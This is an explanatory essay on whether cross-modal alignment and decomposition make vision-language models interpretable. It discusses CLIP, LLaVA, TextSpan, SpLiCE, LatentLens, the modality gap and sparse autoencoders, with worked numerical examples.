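# Do cross-modal alignment and part decomposition make vision-language models interpretable?

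## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. It can pick out the caption that fits a photograph or answer questions about what the photograph shows. The model represents the photograph as long lists of numbers, and a person looking at them cannot tell which relate to a dog and which to the colour of its collar. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers mean and how the model uses them.

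One long-standing proposal for making vision-language models easier to interpret has two parts. The first, alignment, matches the things and relations in an image with the words for them. The second, decomposition, splits the model's representation into pieces that a person can look at one by one, such as objects or named concepts. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, says that decomposition enables "careful interpretation and fine-grained controllability". Yet Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, list the alignment and decomposition of modalities among the special challenges of explaining these models. Whether the proposal works is hard to settle while "aligned", "decomposed" and "interpretable" each have several meanings.

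A picture of a red cube to the left of a blue sphere is enough to distinguish them. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses nearly the same example, keeping the image fixed and changing the caption from "red cube and blue sphere" to "blue cube and red sphere". Both captions contain the same words but only one is true, so a model has to get the binding right, meaning which colour belongs to which object. A model can also get "to the left of" wrong, since swapping the two objects in the caption makes it false without changing which words it contains.

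### Two ways to join images and text

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to images in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the sequence much as a language model processes tokens.

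*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open Google model, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. The model then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 by 16 grid and passes on 256 visual tokens, each representing a square of 56 by 56 pixels. These squares are parts in a sense, but their boundaries come from the grid rather than the objects, so one token may well cover both the edge of the red cube and some of the background. A finer grid seems to help a model locate objects. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), raising the input from 224 to 384 pixels took one encoder from 196 tokens to 576, and its score on RefCOCO, a test of locating the object that a phrase refers to, rose from 63.85 to 71.57. The larger image also carries more detail, so the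 improvement can't be attributed to the number of tokens alone.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a dual encoder trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns the whole image into a single vector, and another turns the whole caption into a vector of the same length. Training pushes the vectors for an image and its own caption close together in a shared embedding space. To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the one whose vector is nearest to the photograph's.

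*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLaVA, which instead feeds the image to a language model that writes answers. LLaVA keeps CLIP's image encoder but uses the grid of patch vectors, $Z$, in place of the single summary vector. A matrix $W$ converts them into $H = W \cdot Z$, vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings, and these enter the prompt as if they were words. The first of two training stages adjusts only $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, to make the right caption more probable. The second stage also adjusts the language model, and for the chatbot version it uses 158,000 examples of instructions and responses.

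The second design usually reuses the image encoder from the first, so how dual encoders learn matters for both. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 image encoders with three language models and trained the resulting 210 models with LLaVA's two-stage recipe. They stress that the encoder determines what visual information is available to the language model. According to *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026), open models such as Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL build on SigLIP-type encoders, which are closely related to CLIP.

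### What the contrastive loss asks for

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. CLIP's is contrastive: it compares each true pair with false pairs from the same batch of examples. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $x_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $y_j$ the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, so that the product $x_i \cdot y_j$ measures their similarity. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the loss as

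$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from all captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. The number $t$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities, and the model learns it along with its other parameters.

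Suppose the batch has two pairs, with invented similarities as follows and $t = 10$.

| | "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" | "a dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the cube and sphere | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Picture of the dog | 0.20 | 0.35 |

For the cube picture, the right caption has probability $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$, or 0.88. For the dog picture, the right caption has probability $e^{3.5}/(e^{3.5}+e^{2})$, or 0.82. The columns give the probability of the right picture for each caption, which is 0.73 for the cube caption and 0.92 for the dog caption. The negative logarithms of these four probabilities are 0.13, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.08, and their average, 0.18, is the loss. If all four similarities were equal, each probability would be 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the other two.

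The loss compares whole images with whole captions and has no separate terms for objects, colours or positions. An encoder that registers only that something cube-like is present can separate these two pairs almost perfectly. If we replace the dog with a correctly captioned picture of a blue cube to the left of a red sphere, encoders that register only which colours and shapes occur will give both pictures the same vector and both captions the same vector. All four similarities are then equal, and the loss stays at 0.69 until the encoders start to record which colour goes with which shape. How strongly training favours learning this binding therefore depends on how often such similar examples appear in the same batch. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, but examples this similar are presumably rare among captions gathered from the web.

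SigLIP's variant of the loss classifies each of the $N \times N$ image-caption combinations separately as matching or not, so it needs no comparison across the batch. Zhai and colleagues introduced it for efficiency. Like the original loss, it scores only whole images against whole captions.

### What can be aligned with what

Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017), in *Multimodal Machine Learning*, defined alignment as finding correspondences between sub-components of instances from two or more modalities, which are channels such as vision or language. For example, a phrase in a caption corresponds to an area of the image, and a step in a recipe corresponds to part of a cooking video. They call alignment explicit when this matching is the model's main goal, and implicit when it is an intermediate, often hidden, step in another task. For example, a captioning model with an attention mechanism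 gives more weight to some areas of the image than to others as it writes each word, though nobody labelled which area belongs to which word.

The meaning of "alignment" has since changed. Li and Tang (2024), in *Multimodal Alignment and Fusion*, describe its aim as placing representations from different modalities in a shared space, which Baltrušaitis and colleagues had treated separately as "coordinated representations". Liu and colleagues likewise call LLaVA's first training stage "feature alignment". Neither CLIP nor LLaVA aligns anything explicitly in the 2017 sense, because neither training loss contains a term for a region or a phrase. Any match between parts is implicit, so researchers have to look for it. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that a modality gap remains even in the shared spaces of CLIP and SigLIP, with image vectors in one region and text vectors in another.

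It helps to ask at which level two things correspond. In the cube scene the candidates are these:

- Whole image and caption: the picture's vector lies nearer to its own caption than to the caption about the dog. Contrastive training aims at this directly.
- Entity: the phrase "red cube" goes with the region that the cube fills.
- Relation: "to the left of" goes with the positions of the two objects, in that order. No single region shows it.
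- Internal feature: the same component inside the model responds to pictures of cubes and to the word "cube".

A model that succeeds at one level of alignment may fail at the next. CLIP matches images with captions well, but Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) report in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that it fails to represent which concepts belong to the same object. Some elements also have no counterpart in the other modality, such as the grey floor under the cube, which the caption doesn't mention, or the word "of", which matches no region of the picture. Baltrušaitis and colleagues list this problem among the difficulties of alignment, along with the scarcity of annotated data and the possibility of several valid matches.

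### What can be split into what

The operations called "decomposition" differ just as much. The simplest divides the image itself into patches, regions or the body parts of an animal. Object-based methods give each object in the scene its own vector, or slot, so the cube would have one slot and the sphere another. A third approach computes a score for each concept on a list written by people, such as "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere"; a concept bottleneck model then predicts its final label from those scores. Sparse methods learn the list instead. A sparse autoencoder, a small added network, rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and the features are named afterwards, if at all.

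How the parts are chosen matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research that starts with human concepts and looks for matching components from research that first takes the network apart and then asks what each piece does. Concepts chosen in advance may miss what the model uses. The paper cites an image model that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a cue that a list of fins, scales and gills would have left out. Starting from the network avoids this problem but may produce pieces that nobody can name. Single neurons, the obvious pieces, are hard to name because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the choice of parts a core open problem.

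### Four tests, and a further claim about rules

Dang and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms people understand. Sharkey and colleagues set a stricter standard, that knowledge of a network's mechanism should let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve a practical goal. A fluent description can be understandable without helping anyone do either. The claim that alignment and decomposition make VLMs interpretable therefore contains several claims, and some can be false even if others are true.

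The weakest version of the claim is that words can describe the representation. For the cube scene, a method might take the image vector and return "cube, sphere, red, blue". Finding that random words fit the vector equally well, or that the description leaves out much of what the vector encodes, would count against this claim. These four words fit the colour-swapped picture as well as the original, so if the two pictures have different vectors, the description leaves out the difference between them.

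Testing whether people understand the description requires experiments on people. Researchers can show participants a feature and its label, and ask them to predict which new images will activate it or what the model will answer. If participants do no better than they would with random features, or with no explanation, the claim fails. Few researchers have run such experiments. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 studies on explaining attention-based models, most published between 2020 and early 2024. It counted 47 uses of qualitative judgement, such as the researchers finding an explanation intuitive, and three studies that measured how people rated explanations or performed with them.

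An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. The common test is to hide parts of the input. If a model says "red" when asked for the cube's colour, and the explanation points to the cube, then hiding the cube should change the answer and hiding the floor should not. If the answer stays the same with the cube hidden, that is evidence against the explanation. A changed answer is weaker evidence in its favour, because an image with a hidden region is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may cause the model to fail. A stricter test scrambles the model's learned weights. If the explanation stays the same afterwards, it cannot depend on what the model learned. None of the 55 studies scrambled the weights. Kibria and colleagues count 18 under faithfulness, but that number is too high, because some of those studies score a model's written explanations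 by their overlap with explanations that people wrote. A model can give the same reasons as people while using others to reach its answer.

The most demanding test is intervention. An experimenter finds the part that is supposed to hold the cube's colour, changes it from red to blue, and leaves everything else alone. The model should then call the cube blue, still call the sphere blue, and still place the cube on the left. The prediction fails if the answer about the cube stays the same or if the other answers change. An experimenter who checks only the cube will miss the second kind of failure. This test exposes a weakness of probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off a model's internal activity. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A probe may read "red cube" off a vector very accurately even though the model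 never uses that information.

All of these tests need a comparison between the model with slots or named concepts and an undivided model of similar size. If both pass a test, the slots or concepts might not be the reason the first model passed.

The claim about rules goes further. If the parts have stable meanings, they could serve as symbols, and a program could apply rules to them (if A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A) or look them up in a store of facts. Systems that combine neural networks with symbols are called neurosymbolic. It would count against the claim if the rules added nothing to what the network does alone. A system could also fail more subtly, by reaching right answers through wrong meanings. Suppose training has attached the symbol RED to blue things and BLUE to red ones, and the only rule checks whether two objects differ in colour. The system will answer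 correctly for the cube and the sphere, and for every other pair of red and blue objects. The mistake will show only when a rule depends on which colour an object is.

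## Can words describe what an image representation contains?

CLIP is well suited to testing whether words can describe what an image representation contains, because its image and text vectors share one space. A researcher can compare any vector in that space with the vectors of thousands of sentences and find the closest. Doing this with the whole image vector gives little more than a caption. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) first split the vector into the contributions of separate parts of the network and then looked for words to describe each part.

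### Writing the image vector as a sum

The split relies on how a Vision Transformer computes its output. Alongside the patch vectors, the network carries one extra vector, the class token, which becomes the summary of the image. Each layer adds something to this vector instead of replacing it, so the final vector equals the starting value plus everything the layers added. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head adds a weighted sum over the positions. Gandelsman and colleagues write the contribution of all attention blocks as

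$$\sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

The sum runs over all layers $l$, heads $h$ and positions $i$. The vector $z_i^{l-1}$ is the input to layer $l$ at position $i$, where position 0 is the class token and the others are patches. The weight of that position in head $h$ is $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ is the head's learned matrix, and $P$ maps the result into the space shared by images and text. The full image vector is this sum plus the contributions of the MLP blocks and the starting value. Adding up the terms for one head or one patch gives its contribution. An image's score with a sentence is an inner product, so before the vector is scaled to length one, the score splits into the same pieces.

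Most of the pieces have little effect on classification. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by replacing pieces with their averages over many images, which removes whatever is specific to one image. Replacing all the MLP contributions lowered the accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-L, on the ImageNet photo collection from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing all the attention layers except the last four also lost little accuracy, which leaves 64 heads to describe.

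The labelling algorithm, TextSpan, starts from 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For a given attention head, it computes the inner product of each description's embedding with the head's contribution to the representation of each of many images. It picks the description whose inner products vary most across images, removes that description's direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

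An invented example with two heads shows why variation is the criterion. Suppose the shared space has only two directions. The first number in each vector is its score with "a red object", and the second is its score with "a cube".

| Picture | Head A | Head B | Image vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.7) |
| Red sphere | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3) |
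| Blue cube | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Blue sphere | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3) |

The red cube scores 0.6 with "a red object", and 0.5 of that comes from head A. Only the first number of head A changes between pictures, so TextSpan labels the head "a red object". Head B gets "a cube" for the same reason. If we replace head A with its average, (0.3, 0.1), all four pictures score 0.4 for red and their cube scores don't change.

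The descriptions of some real heads are nearly this consistent. The top descriptions for one head in ViT-L are a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and for another they are mostly numbers of people or things. Other heads have descriptions that make no sense as a group, such as one whose top five are a bowl, a bottle, "nostalgic pathways", a laptop and a reflective ocean view. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, have one only in combination with other heads, or respond to something that none of the 3,498 sentences describes. Still, the descriptions capture more than random directions do. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express, accuracy was 72.77%, and random directions gave lower accuracy however many they used.

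Better evidence comes from using the labels to predict what happens when a head is removed. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds, and models tend to go by the background. Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to find heads that seemed to deal with location, then replaced those heads with their averages. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to only 57.7%, even in the best of five tries. The gains were smaller in two other CLIP models, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B (52.3% with random heads) and from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H (37.0% with random heads). So the labels identify heads that matter for this error, though how much they matter depends heavily on the model. The analysis also covers only direct contributions,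 not the effects a head has by changing the input to later layers.

### Other models and smaller parts

Many image encoders have no matching text encoder. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, split such models into components in a similar way and learned a linear map from each component into CLIP's space. They trained the maps so that the mapped contributions add up to roughly CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps every map close to a rotation, which preserves the relative strength of different features.

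They could check the resulting labels on DeiT, a model trained to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because DeiT has its own vector for each class. For each component they found the ten best-fitting classes with DeiT's vectors, and again by way of CLIP. On average 18.5% of the labels matched exactly, against 8% when a single map served all components. Chance would give about 1%, so the translation carries real information, but most of the labels change when the route does. (Some of the mismatches are near misses.)

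Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that one component may encode several features and several components may encode the same one, so they scored every component for every feature instead of labeling components. Removing the ten components that scored high for location and low for birds raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP, and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, which learned from images without labels or captions. These figures compare accuracy before and after the removal, so they don't show what removing ten random components would have done.

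*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) splits the image representation into parts smaller than attention heads. It studies versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older, convolutional design. Each neuron in the last convolutional block affects the output through every head of a final attention layer, so the image vector is a sum of contributions from all neuron-head pairs. Each pair contributes along almost exactly one direction. Replacing every pair's contribution with its single best direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons cut it to 66.9%.

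A single direction is easier to label than a cloud of vectors, but the labels vary in quality. Bu and Gandelsman wrote each direction as a weighted sum of common English words. For one pair, whose strongest images show butterflies on clothing, the top words are "butterfly" (2.64), "roses" (−1.17) and "grizzlies" (0.91). Another pair belongs to a neuron that responds to pictures of people, and its top words are "cnn" (1.26), "cto" (−1.25) and "varsity" (−0.99). These words help rebuild the vector accurately, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them. The pairs also remain polysemantic, meaning one pair responds to several unrelated things.

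### The gap between image vectors and text vectors

All of this assumes that image vectors and text vectors are comparable, which in CLIP is only partly true. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, averaged CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs and, separately, for their captions. The two averages lay 0.82 apart, in a space where every vector has length one. They define the modality gap as the difference between the averages:

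$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

with $x_i$ for images and $y_i$ for captions.

Liang and colleagues trace the modality gap to the start of training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. The contrastive loss then keeps them apart. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including the loss, mismatched pairs, too little training and biased data.

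Take four invented vectors in which the first two numbers carry the meaning and the third carries only the modality:

| | Vector | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cube | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.4, −0.4, 0) |
| Picture of a dog | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (−0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| Caption "a cube" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | (0.4, −0.4, 0) |
| Caption "a dog" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | (−0.4, 0.4, 0) |

The caption "a cube" has a similarity of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with the picture of a cube, and 0.36 with the caption "a dog". A search for "a cube" through pictures and captions together would therefore rank the caption "a dog" above the picture of a cube. The gap in this example is 1.2, wider than CLIP's, but the same error happens in practice. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for Mount Fuji that ranks a photograph of the mountain below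 the unrelated text "this is a great paper".

They correct this by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector, as in the last column. The matching picture and caption then coincide. On collections that mix text and images, the correction raised a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 26 percentage points.

The gap does much less harm when all the candidates are captions, because shifting every caption by a constant changes every score by the same amount. The picture of a cube scores 0.28 with "a cube" and −0.36 with "a dog", so the right caption ranks first without any correction. Consistent with this, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) found in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that training models with an added loss that closes the gap barely changed retrieval but improved clustering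 considerably.

The nearest caption is therefore a fairly reliable guide to what an image contains, but its similarity score is not. We can't tell from a similarity of 0.28 whether a cube is present, since two unrelated captions may score higher with each other. TextSpan avoids part of the problem because a constant offset in a head's output doesn't affect how the output varies. The correction also has drawbacks, since the averages depend on which images and captions go into them, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that narrowing the gap after training made models perform worse in some experiments.

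### Rewriting an image vector as a sum of words

The gap becomes a real obstacle when the aim is to rebuild an image vector out of word vectors. Words sit in one cone and images in another, and adding up words with positive weights never leaves the words' cone. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, therefore subtract the averages first. They then look for weights $w$, none of them negative, that minimise

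$$\|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

where $z$ is the corrected image vector and the columns of $C$ are the corrected vectors of 15,000 words and two-word phrases, the most common in a large collection of web captions. The first term is small when the weighted sum of words lies close to the image vector. The second adds up the weights, so that most of them end up at zero. Between 5 and 20 words usually remain, few enough for a person to read.

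When Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's own vectors with SpLiCE's word sums, the model kept much of its accuracy at classifying images, and did far better than when they used 15,000 random vectors in place of the words. But the word sums were often no closer to CLIP's original vectors than sums of random vectors were. The researchers conclude that the words capture the meaning and miss non-semantic "noise".

 

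The first test deserves less weight than they give it. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of class names, so a description can score well by keeping only the part of the image vector that words can express. What the words miss may be noise or visual detail that no short phrase captures. A sum of words also leaves out binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object.

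An incomplete description can still be useful. Bhalla and colleagues added up the words for whole classes of CIFAR100, a standard set of small images, and found "bra" and "swimwear" among the top ten for the class "woman". They checked the class's 600 images by hand and found at least 70 of women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

### Image tokens inside a language model

Models like LLaVA feed an image into a language model as a sequence of tokens, so describing the image representation means describing each token. Two older methods do this with the model's own vocabulary. EmbeddingLens compares an image token's vector with the embedding matrix, the table of input vectors for text tokens. LogitLens passes the image token's vector directly to the output layer, skipping any remaining layers, and reads off the most probable next words.

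In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that both make the wrong comparison. By the middle of a language model, even the vector for an ordinary word no longer resembles its entry in the embedding matrix, because it has absorbed information from the surrounding sentence. So they ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored the vectors of words in context at several layers. They describe an image token by the stored words whose vectors are closest to its own, together with the sentences those words came from. For a patch showing part of a tower, the method might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

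GPT-5 scored the methods. It was given the image with the patch marked and each method's top five words, and a token counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. GPT-5 agreed substantially with human judges on 1,020 cases. The criterion is generous, since a word also counts if it names something related to the patch or something elsewhere in the image. But it was the same for all three methods, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them.

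When image tokens first enter the language model, the word representations closest to them tend to come from its middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. The image tokens therefore seem to resemble words that the model has already partly processed.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) started with a word and made an image to match it. For "Jupiter", for example, they took the model's internal vector for the word at a chosen layer and subtracted the average vector for 100 other words. Then they adjusted a plain grey image over 600 steps until its representation at that layer pointed in the same direction. They added random shifts and noise during this process, which discouraged patterns that only the original model would respond to. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, what it showed.

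They did this for over 100 concepts in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 could already recognise about half of the pictures for animals and activities, 70% for seasons and 30% for celebrations. Earlier work had found that images and text align only in the middle or late layers, but some of it relied on LogitLens, which works best on late layers.

GPT-5 was told the category when these rates were measured, and with four seasons to choose from, a guess is right a quarter of the time. When it wasn't told the category, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some of the pictures also contained the written word, which shows a link between text in images and ordinary text more than a link between the word and the thing's appearance. Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 in Gemma, but not in a second model, InternVL 3, which was tested on animals. A failure is weak evidence against a match,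 because the search may have missed a suitable picture. The successes are stronger evidence, and they show that for at least some concepts, the match between image and word exists from the start.

### Alignment without paired training

In all the models so far, at least the part that connects images and text was trained on pairs of the two. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts some alignment even without pairs. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they are trained on images or text.

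The usual test uses 1,024 captioned images. For each image, researchers use a vision model to find the ten most similar images, and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, and about 0.01 would be expected by chance. The test never compares an image with a caption, so the modality gap doesn't affect the score, but a high score also doesn't show which words describe a particular image.

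*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports alignment scores above 0.3 for vision and text models that were never trained together, when the captions are good. These scores are higher than those of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on image-text pairs, but lower than that of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model also trained on pairs. Two models of the same modality score about 0.5. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the best score for models not trained together was 0.143. Better language models scored higher when the captions were detailed, but skill at mathematics made no significant difference.

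How much this agreement means depends on how fine a distinction the test requires. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more images to choose from. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million images, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car is often just another car, and both models find it, but in a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew along with the collection, as we would expect if the models share broad categories and little else.

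Part of the disagreement may come from the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that any one caption describes a scene only partially and somewhat arbitrarily, so even two models that represented the scene identically would not get a perfect score. But Koepke and colleagues tried richer captions, which did not produce fine-grained agreement. Unpaired training seems to give models enough common structure to match a picture of a car with the word "car", but not enough to describe that car in detail.

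### From the nearest description to what the model uses

A search for the nearest description always returns one, so getting a description back proves very little about the image representation. In a November 2026 update to LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues explain why its results had dropped in some layers of three models. A few stored text vectors had become the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the image showed. The researchers changed only the method of comparison, rescaling each dimension to remove these "hubs", and the share of interpretable image tokens then stayed at roughly 50–80% across layers.

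Two methods can also give different but equally sensible descriptions of the same vector. For an image that contains the printed word "couch", LatentLens, which describes what the token resembles, returns "couch". LogitLens, which describes what the model might write next, may return "potato". Neither shows whether the token affects the model's answer to a question about the image.

Finding that out takes an intervention, and the conclusion depends on what the intervention changes. Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the SpLiCE descriptions of celebrity photographs. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. This shows that the words in the description can be edited separately. But the classifier worked from the rewritten vectors, so the result is only weak evidence of how CLIP's original vectors carry the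 same information. The Waterbirds experiments provide stronger evidence because they removed parts of the network's own output.

Even a removal that changes nothing is hard to interpret. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet store useful features several times over. In MaxViT, one of the larger models they studied, averaging out the last four layers hardly affected accuracy. A component there could have an accurate label and contribute to every answer, yet removing it would hardly change accuracy because other components carry the same information. Removing components in groups, as the Waterbirds experiments did, reduces this problem if the labels identify every component in the group.

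There is less evidence about image tokens inside language models. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied whether their descriptions are relevant to what the model does. They suggest testing this by removing interpretable and uninterpretable tokens and comparing the effects on the model's performance.

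## Do images and text activate the same internal features?

A picture's vector can lie close to a caption's vector even if they share no parts, just as different sets of numbers can add up to nearly the same total. Alignment between internal features is stricter, since the same component has to respond both to pictures of cubes and to the word "cube".

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues drew attention to the possibility that images and text activate the same features in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They found neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. But the writing was part of an image, so these neurons don't show that CLIP's image and text encoders share features. Because single neurons are hard to label, researchers looking for shared features now mostly use sparse autoencoders.

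### Rewriting a vector with a learned dictionary

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors inside another model. The SAE's encoder turns a vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps as

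$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\top}(x-b)\right)\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}z+b$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and uses the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ to give each feature a score. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's activation, then adds the results and the offset to get the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. Training makes the distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2$ small. Some SAEs replace the TopK step with a penalty on the total activation in the loss.

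An SAE learns its directions, so they have no names at first, whereas SpLiCE uses the directions of known words. To label an SAE feature, researchers collect the images or texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common.

Here is an invented example with four features and $K=2$. The numbers are the scores before the TopK step.

| Feature | Picture of a red cube | Caption "a red cube" |
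|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Plain background | 0.3 | 0 |
| Short caption | 0 | 0.5 |

The features kept for the picture are "cube" and "red", while those kept for the caption are "red" and "short caption". The cube feature is therefore active only for the picture, although it fits the caption too. Whether a feature counts as shared depends partly on which other features compete with it.

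### Most features in the shared space belong to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each model they used 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Their SAEs use BatchTopK, which limits active features across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more than others.

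They measure how far each feature $i$ belongs to images or text with a modality score:

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. A feature that only images activate scores 1, one that only text activates scores 0, and one that both activate equally scores 0.5. If the red cube and its caption were the whole dataset, the cube feature would score 1 and the red feature would score 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45.

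In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and a smaller group scored around 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its average activation, which they call its energy, almost all the weight was on features that respond to one modality.

An SAE starts training from random weights, so a feature might be an accident of one training run. To check this, five SAEs were trained on the same SigLIP2 vectors, each with 4,096 features, and the features of two runs were paired so that their directions were as similar as possible. The average similarity between paired features was only 0.16 over all features, but 0.92 over the 512 most used in each run, which carry about 99% of the total activation.

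The preference for one modality is strongest among heavily used features, so it can't be an accident of the starting weights. It doesn't seem to come from the mix of training data either. Switching from five images per text to five texts per image changed how many image and text features the SAE learned, but the most active features stayed much the same. Rarely used features may not reappear in another training run, even those with clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts.

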